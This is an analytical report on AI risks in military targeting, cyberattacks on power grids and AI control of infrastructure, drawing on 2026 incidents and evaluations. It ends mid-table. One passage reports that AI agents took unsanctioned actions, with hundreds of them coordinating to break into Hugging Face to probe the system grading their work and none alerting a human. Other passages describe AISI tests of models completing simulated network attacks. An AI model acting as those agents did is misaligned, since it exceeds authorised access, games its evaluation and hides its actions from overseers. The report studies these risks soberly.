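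John Hawley studied the shootdowns for the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he reports that tests had already shown that the software misclassified some tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the warnings did not reach operator training. The army drilled crews in routines more than in judgement, and tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. Hawley cautions against blaming the crews, since they "did what they had been trained to do".

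After the F/A-18's loss, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Defense Science Board later recommended more operator control. Either change removes some risk, but neither would clearly have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down could already choose whether to fire and lacked the time and independent information to choose well.

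These lessons about people probably apply to AI-aided weapons too, but the technical fix may not, because errors in a learned model are harder to trace than the Patriot's overly broad criteria.

### Experiments on automation bias

The shootdowns cannot show how often people follow bad advice, because inquiries focus on cases that ended in deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured reliance on advice directly among about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

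Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

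People with some knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more have learned its limits.

This tentatively supports training. Half the advice was right, so people who changed their answers were relying on it but not necessarily making a mistake. Participants averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have given 50%, so many had good reason to want help. The curve is also uncertain at the high-knowledge end. Only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly, so few could have had a very high knowledge score.

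In a newer experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

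The difference is encouraging, but training may not explain all of it. The cadets were already better at the task during practice, getting 77% correct compared with the public's 52%, and the public had taken part three years earlier. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but they couldn't adjust for everything that leads people to join the army.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. They acknowledge that this measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answer. The figure probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice, because it seems to include participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected it about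 nine times in ten.

Cadets also followed advisers described as extensively tested nearly twice as often as those described as still in testing. The researchers consider this trust well judged, but in the experiment the descriptions were unrelated to the advisers' accuracy. The cadets were therefore relying on a worthless assurance, much as the Patriot crews did.

Nobody in either experiment was in danger, and neither measured what happens when software misses a threat and people fail to notice. Long use might also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate. If software is wrong about 10% of targets and reviewers catch half of the errors, mistaken approvals make up 5% of all recommendations. If better software is wrong about only 2% but its reviewers catch a tenth of the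 errors, the figure falls to 1.8%, so the better software is still safer even though human review adds very little.

### AI-aided targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said operators had only seconds to judge each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think that account is likely incorrect, based on later reporting by The Washington Post. They think the results reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target.

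Some errors would then result from the policy itself. If commanders accept targets that have a 90% chance of being correct, they should expect about ten wrong ones in every 100, even if every reviewer follows the rules. The account does not link either system to a particular strike, so we can't tell from it how many deaths software errors caused.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Military Times reported that UN and Iranian officials put the deaths at 168 or more. A UN mission later counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

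The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which still listed it as a military facility.

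The AI system Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far shows that software alone chose to attack the school. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

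Former officials also blame people for an earlier step. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had compiled over decades. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since Maven could have recommended a site that people had wrongly classified years before. The public evidence supports the claims that the database was wrong and that AI helped with targeting, but it does not show that an AI error caused the strike.

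Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but that they had little reason to doubt the record without comparing old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did an optional check of the underlying intelligence. The speed of the campaign may have made such checks harder. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though many people can review targets at once and much of the list existed before the war.

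### When two automated forces meet

The allies hit by Patriot missiles in 2003 did not fire back, but a similar mistake between enemies could start a fight. Suppose two rival navies patrol with armed drones that are allowed to defend themselves without human approval. One side's software misclassifies a sharp turn as an attack and fires. The other side's drones detect the missile and shoot back, and both networks pass the alarm to nearby ships, which switch to automatic defence. If one side or the other acts every two seconds, there will be 30 actions in a minute, which is how long the Patriot crew had to judge one radar track.

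By the time commanders intervened, they would be getting most of their information from the systems already fighting. SIPRI warns that a recommendation nobody can explain may push decision-makers towards action, and that an opponent could trick an AI system into misjudging a threat. It also notes that wars with several fronts leave more room for misinterpretation.

Some links in this chain have happened, but nobody has documented the whole of it.

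| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Software mistakes a harmless aircraft for an attack | observed in both Patriot shootdowns |
| People approve the attack under time pressure | observed |
| One mistaken report makes another more believable | observed with the F/A-18 |
| The side under threat attacks in response to a mistake | partly observed: an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery in 2003, believing it was an enemy system |
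| Two automated forces exchange fire before people can stop them | conjecture |
| The exchange spreads to nuclear forces | conjecture |

The nearest recorded parallel is from financial markets, where automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes on 6 May 2010. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. The firebreaks that Kimball wants in command systems would serve the same purpose.

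Weapons have physical limits that financial trades don't, which should slow a conflict down. Drones run out of missiles and can only attack what is within range. A local clash might end for lack of ammunition, and governments would probably have to send more forces before it became a war. The danger therefore depends on how many units are allowed to fire automatically and whether one unit's alarm can set off the rest.

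### The case for the machine

A frightened soldier may shoot too soon. When software runs a weapon with no crew, a commander can set it to wait for more evidence. The Patriot crew had good reason to fear a missile aimed at their radar. An army could accept the loss of a battery with nobody in it, so an uncrewed battery could have waited, which would probably have saved the Tornado.

People also reject correct information from machines. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board, nearly a hundred times as many as died in the two Patriot shootdowns together. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while some of the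 crew reported that it was descending.

Automation can also save lives. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic system would be necessary against a heavy missile attack. Requiring careful human approval every time could lead to deaths in such an attack.

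AI might also have prevented the Minab strike. Albergotti argues that a closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare military databases with public maps and flag any mismatch for a person to check. That use of AI seems easier to defend than automatic attack, since a false alarm would only waste time.

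The general claim that machines distinguish targets better than people do is less well supported. Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. Even with perfect object recognition, some judgements would remain hard, such as whether a man with a rifle is trying to surrender.

Greater accuracy may also encourage more attacks. An army that strikes 50 targets a day and gets 2% wrong makes one mistake a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American use of Maven in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose after AI entered targeting, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise does not prove that AI was responsible, because the number of strikes or the rules for them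 may also have changed.

### A record that could settle the question

A list of mistaken strikes would not be enough to show how often human reviewers catch errors. Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 30 of the wrong ones, so the other 20 lead to mistaken strikes. A better system might make only 20 wrong recommendations, all of which its reviewers approve. Outsiders would see 20 mistaken strikes in both cases, although reviewers caught 60% of the errors in the first and none in the second.

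Armed forces would therefore have to log every recommendation, including rejected ones, along with how long the reviewer spent on it and what information they consulted. Investigators who do not depend on the same database would have to establish what each target was. They would also need the results for similar targets that people chose without AI, and the number of valid targets that reviewers wrongly rejected.

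Such a comparison is feasible in a large war. If 2% of one kind of strike and 1% of the other were mistaken, a study would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the Iran war, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. Secrecy is probably a greater obstacle than the number of strikes, as is the difficulty of finding out who died in places that investigators cannot reach.

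Exercises could answer part of the question sooner. Airport security services already test their staff by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. Armed forces could insert known errors into AI recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 60 out of 100, the true rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. To test whether reviewers look for evidence outside the shared database, some of the errors should also appear in it, such as a school still listed as a barracks.

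## Could AI-enabled attacks disable a country's power grid?

Requiring a person's approval can stop a machine's mistake, but not a person who means to cause harm. Someone who wanted to hurt a whole country might attack its power grid, because hospitals, water pumps, phones and payments all need electricity. AI could help an attacker find security flaws, write code and understand unfamiliar equipment.

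Catastrophe here means $100 billion in damage, the figure the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) used in its study of the American grid. No known cyberattack on a grid has come close to causing that much.

### How a grid collapses and recovers

A grid stores little electricity, so power stations must generate almost exactly what customers use from one second to the next. Large generators spin in step with one another. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 hertz (50 in Europe). Engineers estimate how fast it begins to change with a simple formula:

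rate of change = normal frequency × (supply − demand) / (2 × H)

Supply and demand are shares of the grid's total generating capacity. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could replace the grid's full output. If H is 4 seconds and power stations supplying 10% of capacity suddenly disconnect, the frequency starts to fall by 60 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 hertz per second. A grid normally stays within a small fraction of a hertz of its target, so nobody could correct this by hand. Automatic systems raise output elsewhere and, if that is not enough, disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied.

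Lines, generators and transformers (which change the voltage) also have protective devices that disconnect them when conditions become unsafe. Each disconnection prevents damage but can start a cascade. Rajkumar, Ştefanov and colleagues, in *Cyber Attacks on Power Grids*, trace cascades to several statistically rare events happening together. Such a coincidence is unlikely in ordinary operation, but an attacker might be able to cause several faults at once. A grid's good record in normal years is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with a deliberate attack.

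Restoring power after a large, long outage begins with assessing what has happened to the system, according to the US National Academies. After a collapse, operators use the few power stations that can start without outside electricity to restart the others. They then reconnect customers in blocks, keeping supply and demand balanced. If the equipment is intact, most customers usually get power back within a day or two, but a large transformer can take many months to replace because manufacturers build it to order.

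The devices that spread a blackout therefore also keep it short. To cause a long blackout, an attacker would have to damage equipment or keep disrupting the recovery.

### What a $100 billion blackout would take

Matthew van der Merwe examined both routes in the July 2026 GovAI report. He estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That comes to $1,000 a person, or about 60% of weekly American economic output per person, which is about $1,700. This seems reasonable because some businesses have generators and others could catch up later, though spoiled goods and damaged equipment would add to the loss.

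GovAI says this would be four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The best-documented case for comparison is the attack of December 2015 in Ukraine, which left about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours:

(100,000,000 × 168 hours) / (225,000 × 6 hours) ≈ 12,000

The claim holds even though a customer is an account, usually for a household or business, rather than one person. If each Ukrainian account served 2.5 people, the ratio would fall to about 5,000, which is still closer to 10,000 than to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale.

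In GovAI's two routes, an attacker either physically damages critical equipment or triggers a cascading blackout and then sustains it. Sustaining a blackout is much harder than it may sound, because the attacker no longer has the advantage of surprise. In 2015, Ukrainian crews drove to substations and worked the switches by hand, and an attacker would have to thwart efforts like that for a week.

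GovAI found no single technical step that would stop an attacker on either route. The main limit is coordinating different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Suppose an attacker has to stay hidden at 100 sites until a chosen day, and defenders have a 2% chance of discovering each intrusion before then. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that all 100 stay hidden is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A single discovery could alert the other companies if companies share what they find.

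An older scenario by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge put the losses from a cyberattack on the American grid even higher, at about $243 billion, and above $1 trillion in an extreme version, according to SecurityBrief UK. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in a policy memo that the scenario required only 10% of the targeted generators to fail. The Council also thinks security measures would be unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary. Getting into one utility may be fairly easy for a skilled team even if bringing down half a country for a week is extremely hard, so this view doesn't necessarily conflict with GovAI's.

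GovAI set out to decide whether this scenario should serve as a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which developers must take costly precautions. It concluded that $100 billion is a poor choice of threshold. An AI system that let unskilled people attack on this scale would probably create worse dangers in other fields first. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, so AI would change less for them. GovAI suggested $10 billion as a more useful threshold, since attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier.

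At the same cost per hour, $10 billion in damage corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week, or 100 million for 17 hours. In the 17-hour version, the attacker would have to start a huge cascade of failures but not keep the power off for long, which helps explain why GovAI considers the smaller attack easier. Even so, it would be more than 1,000 times as large as the Ukrainian attack. In 2017, a different kind of cyberattack caused more than $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate, when Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that erased data on computers around the world.

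The argument for a lower threshold is convincing as advice about what to prioritize. It is less reassuring about the danger itself, because precautions against AI-designed pathogens, for example, would not necessarily stop a model from helping someone attack a grid.

### Attacks on energy and water systems

Cyberattacks have had physical effects since at least 2010, when the Stuxnet program reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Modern AI probably played no part in Stuxnet, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The 2015 attack in Ukraine hit three electricity companies and was the first cyberattack known to have caused a power cut, according to Allianz's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). A year later, a second attack in Ukraine cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

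Russia has done far more damage to Ukraine's power grid with explosives than with cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* found that some cyberattacks caused limited, short interruptions, whereas physical attacks brought the grid to the brink of collapse in late 2022. Power Magazine counts 1,225 attacks on Ukraine's energy system in 2025, more than in the previous three years combined. In early 2026, some areas, including Kyiv, went without electricity for 17 hours or more a day, according to the International Energy Agency. If outages that long affected just a million people, each day would involve more than ten times the disruption of the 2015 cyberattack.

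Criminals have disrupted infrastructure too. In May 2021, a gang attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline and demanded money. Drivers on the East Coast faced shortages and bought fuel in a panic. Allianz also describes how, that same year, a hacker raised the amount of lye in the water supply of Oldsmar, Florida, before a worker reversed the change. That case is doubtful evidence because the city's former manager has since blamed an employee's mistake.

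In January 2026, US Cyber Command reportedly turned power off and on in Venezuela during the operation to capture President Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. The outage might have been larger than the one in the Ukrainian attack, but even if it cut off a million people for six hours, GovAI's scenario would be 2,800 times larger.

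Later in the year, hackers linked to Iran attacked internet-accessible controllers at American water and energy companies, causing downtime and financial loss, as Tom's Hardware's *US cybersecurity agency issues an urgent alert* reported. In July, attackers hit more than 100 American water facilities, 30 of them in Minnesota, according to the Center for AI Safety. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that one town kept its supply only because it had a water tower. In other towns, water pressure changed and officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution.

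A small British power plant also closed for four days in July after a cyberattack. The government said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The Jerusalem Post quoted a government source who called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". Newspapers blamed hackers linked to Iran. The government confirmed the incident but did not formally blame anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*.

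| Attack | Main effect | Known part of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian centrifuges, 2010 | about 1,000 machines ruined | probably none |
| Ukraine, 2015 | about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | none known |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | fuel shortages | none known |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | power off and on during a raid | none reported |
| American water systems, July 2026 | a plant shutdown, pressure changes, advice to boil water | suspected, extent unclear |
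| British power plant, July 2026 | one small plant closed for four days | suspected, unconfirmed |

Some other reported cases may not have been attacks. On 27 November 2026, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that a cyberattack, possibly by Iran, had blacked out several Israeli cities, but described the report as early and unconfirmed. Earlier that month, Microsoft, American air traffic control and several banks had outages within days of one another. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) says officials found no evidence that these outages were connected or malicious. Blaming a hostile state too soon could be dangerous, since a government might retaliate for an equipment failure.

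### What AI changed in 2026

The most official evidence of AI's role concerns preparation for attacks. On 19 August, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers in the United States (NSA, 2026). These small computers run pumps, valves, switches and other machinery. The agencies described hackers doing reconnaissance and developing attack capabilities. Their warning covered energy, water, chemicals, food production and other sectors.

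That does not prove that AI caused the failures in July. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) links the two by reporting that the type of device named in the warning played a key role in the water attacks. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. Even if he is right, that would not show that the group used AI in each attack, or that it would have failed without AI.

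Experts told Axios that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers needed to get into these systems, but had not fundamentally changed how they did it. In the past, attackers might have had to buy a controller or study its technical manuals before they could use one in an attack.

Saving labour matters most when there are many small targets. The Center for AI Safety reports an analysis of American wastewater plants by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Each plant serves too few people to be worth much of a hacker's effort. If a hacker needed 40 hours per plant, attacking a hundred plants would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. If AI cut the time to two hours per plant, the same attacks would take five weeks.

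A hundred attacks of this kind would do a lot of harm, but they would mostly cause separate local failures, whereas coordinated failures on one grid might cause a national collapse. An increase in the number of attacks is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a $100 billion blackout. The same caution applies to Bloomberg's report, also relayed by the Center for AI Safety, that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had more than doubled their number of attacks with AI.

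AI has not replaced human attackers either. Charl van der Walt's team at the security firm Orange Cyberdefense found no incident among those it analysed that was fully automated and run by AI, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian report on a Financial Times analysis. The team recorded about 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 7,100 in all of 2025. But cases had been rising steeply since 2020, when the team recorded about 1,500, so AI cannot explain the whole trend.

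### Simulated attacks by AI models

Researchers can test how much an AI model can do alone by giving it a practice network to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

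The most relevant test for a power grid is Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computing, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts in results published in May. It also completed the simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three.

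Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on the company network could be chance. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative because it shows that a model can finish such an attack.

Both simulations were easier than a real attack. AISI says they had no active defenders, lacked some common security tools, and did not penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Success against a simulated control system also doesn't show that a grid would collapse, since real operators can isolate equipment and send crews to run it by hand.

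Avoiding detection would matter a great deal in a coordinated attack. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts but sets off an alarm in most of them would be close to useless to an attacker who needs 100 intrusions to stay secret, though it could be useful to a criminal who needs only one victim.

These limits may not last, because progress is fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could finish alone had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI is unsure whether a faster trend has begun.

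At 4.7 months per doubling, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. If a model could handle tasks that take an expert 20 hours in spring 2026, it would handle 1,000-hour tasks, or about six months of one expert's work, a little over two years later. This extrapolation could easily be wrong, partly because AISI measured the trend on a narrow set of tasks. A long task for one expert also differs from a campaign that needs several kinds of expert at once.

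### Agents that broke into real systems

AI agents also reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and an agent got into an Australian Medicare portal. In the UK institute's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, some of them against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

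These incidents involved ordinary computer systems and their data. None is known to have damaged machinery or cut off a service that people depend on for their safety. To black out even one town, an agent would have to get from an office network into the control network, understand the equipment there and overcome its physical protections. The agents at Hugging Face were instead looking for information about the automatic system that graded their work.

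But how they worked is relevant to GovAI's conclusion that coordination is the main limit. According to the Center for AI Safety, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack and divided it into eight workstreams. One agent delegated research tasks to others to avoid duplication. None of the 1,200 alerted a human. A human group of that size would need managers, wages and a great deal of trust, and one of its members might well reveal the plan.

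The agents coordinated against one company rather than hundreds of separately defended sites, and they sometimes interfered with one another. But they did some of the work that GovAI considers hardest for an attacker. Organising many attacks may become easier sooner than a test of one model on one network would suggest.

Amodei went much further in September 2026, warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, which draws on the same Financial Times analysis. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, and other specialists think such scenarios distract from the attacks that people already carry out with AI. The events of 2026 support Lee's view of current attacks, but they don't show what agents will be able to do in a year.

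### Who would want to do it

GovAI thinks that fear of retaliation or escalation makes the countries most able to disable a rival's grid significantly less willing to do so outside active conflict. Past intrusions and attacks fit this view. Chinese hackers have got into American energy systems without causing outages, and CSIS interprets the intrusions as a sign that China is interested in disrupting such targets, including in a future conflict. Russia cut off power in Ukraine while supporting an armed conflict there, and the reported American operation in Venezuela accompanied a raid.

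If that pattern continues, a large grid attack is most likely during a war or in the days before one. An annual average would be misleading because it would hide how much the risk rises in those periods, just as the significance of a nuclear alarm depends on whether there is a crisis. AI may also influence a state's decision to attack more by making success seem likelier than by making the attack possible, since a government has little reason to risk retaliation for an attack that will probably fail.

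A state could also choose a smaller attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a scenario in which an attacker cuts power to about a million American customers, aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. At GovAI's implied cost of about $6 per person per hour, and with 2.5 people per customer, a one-day blackout would cost about $360 million, so it would have to last most of a week to cost $2 billion. The attack would therefore be harder to carry out than the number of customers makes it seem, but the scenario is much closer to past attacks than GovAI's is.

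Criminals have a reason not to destroy the economy that pays them, but they may misjudge the effects of an attack, as the panic over Colonial Pipeline shows. Terrorist groups might want maximum damage but have lacked the skill to cause it. AI could matter most for them, and for states that are already in a conflict and can attack small utilities but not a whole grid. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that high costs and restricted access had kept many criminals from using AI, but that these barriers are starting to matter less. One reason is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, are improving.

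The threat of retaliation may not deter an AI agent acting on its own. But the agent would still need a reason to black out a grid, and a deliberate, lasting blackout would be an odd goal because it could also shut down the computers the agent runs on. It is easier to imagine an agent damaging the grid as a side effect of another task, though such damage would be much less likely than a deliberate attack to hit hundreds of targets in the right order.

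### Whether defenders can keep up

The Center for AI Safety thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker can search thousands of systems for one weakness, while defenders have to repair each device. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to gain more from AI. Each view could be right for different organisations. A large software company can use AI to find a flaw and send every customer a fix. A small waterworks may have nobody to install the fix, and may have to stop a pump during installation.

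*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations like these, which are slow to adopt new technology. It argues that a shortage of human labour used to limit the number of cyberattacks, and that AI could remove this limit. If defenders at these organisations still work at human speed, the gap between them and attackers will widen even if good defensive tools exist.

When flaws are found faster, there is also more work to fix them. Adevărul reported that in August 2026 American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, and that some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. American officials have linked the rush to install software updates to several of November's outages. A grid operator that installs an update hastily could cause the failure the update was meant to prevent.

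Governments have moved slowly. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Since the July attacks, the Trump administration has started a six-month pilot programme to find and fix weaknesses at facilities in Texas, and it hopes to extend the programme nationally. It has also ordered agencies to help local utilities get AI-based security tools, according to S&P Global.

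In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare (Pacifici, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*). Some of these companies sell security products or the AI models that attackers use, so they have an interest in how people respond. Lee, whose firm also sells security, thinks defenders could win but will not.

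Many of the measures NSA recommends are old and do not require AI, such as installing security updates, restricting access, monitoring for unusual activity, and keeping controllers off the internet wherever possible. These measures would make small attacks harder and could leave a larger one with fewer targets. Utilities can also prepare to recover from attacks that succeed. The water tower in Minnesota gave its town time to recover, but a grid has no comparable store of electricity. Its recovery depends instead on spare transformers and on crews who have practised restarting the grid without their usual computers.

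## Could AI that runs infrastructure cause a failure that spreads?

A power grid can also collapse without an attack. Gartner, a business advisory firm, predicts in its press release *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) that AI will cause such a failure by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" rather than a hacker or a storm.

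Catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage, the lower of the Forecasting Research Institute's two thresholds. Gartner does not say how large or how long a shutdown would have to be for its forecast to come true.

### From a wrong setting to a blackout

In Gartner's example, a misconfigured predictive model for a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as a sign of instability. It then unnecessarily cuts off part of the grid from the rest or triggers load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers. This blacks out whole regions or even countries.

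This can happen only if the model can open switches without a person's approval, no other program checks its orders, and the disconnections cover a large area before anyone reverses them.

The trade news site CybersecAsia objects that Gartner published a press release, not a study that fully explains its method, though Gartner offers the underlying report to its clients. CybersecAsia argues that how companies deploy and monitor AI matters more than the AI itself, and that automated accounts with too many privileges are a more immediate problem. But the experts it quotes are chief executives of security firms, who have products to sell.

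A rough calculation shows how bold the forecast is. The G20 has 19 member countries, apart from the European Union and the African Union, and the forecast covers about three years, which makes 57 country-years. If each country had an independent 5% chance of such a shutdown each year, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95^57 ≈ 95%

Anyone who is 95% sure of the forecast therefore expects each country to suffer such a shutdown about once every 20 years, even though no shutdown from this cause has been confirmed so far. That rate seems too high for national blackouts, but it is more plausible if a few hours' stoppage at one port would count.

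### What AI does in infrastructure today

Gartner writes that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. Grid organisations describe a more modest role. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes models that improve forecasts and give operators recommendations at critical moments. Texas RE (2026), which monitors that grid's reliability, says AI "supports human decisions". The trade publication Utility Dive reports that utilities also use AI to manage trees near power lines and to adjust customers' demand. In September 2026, it reported that New York's regulators had audited utilities' use of AI and saw a risk in the utilities' "growing dependency" on it.

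The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries have published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of its uses at each level of an industrial site:

| Level | What AI may do there |
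|---|---|
| Local controllers | balance loads, detect anomalies, keep a machine in a known safe state |
| Supervision of one process | spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| Supervision of a whole site | predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| Business networks | improve workflows and analyse data copied from the control systems |

Some AI therefore already controls infrastructure directly, but mostly in the form of small models with narrow, local tasks. Language models typically work at the business level. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information.

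The division of work is similar in other sectors. Water companies use AI to forecast demand, find leaks and plan pumping. In air traffic control, software helps predict delays, while human controllers instruct pilots. Hospitals use AI to read scans and warn staff about patients who may be getting worse. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues found that a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases at a Michigan hospital system. An error like this could harm patients in hundreds of hospitals that use the same model, but one hospital's mistake would not cause another's.

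No public investigation has blamed a large outage in any of these four sectors on AI control. This is only mildly reassuring, because AI has seldom had enough control to cause one. Investigators might also miss the contribution of a bad forecast made hours earlier. Three large failures that did not involve AI give a better idea of how Gartner's chain could unfold.

| Failure | What stopped working | Time to spread | Recovery |
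|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | power for about 50 million people | about seven minutes, after more than an hour of unnoticed trouble | up to four days, longer in parts of Ontario |
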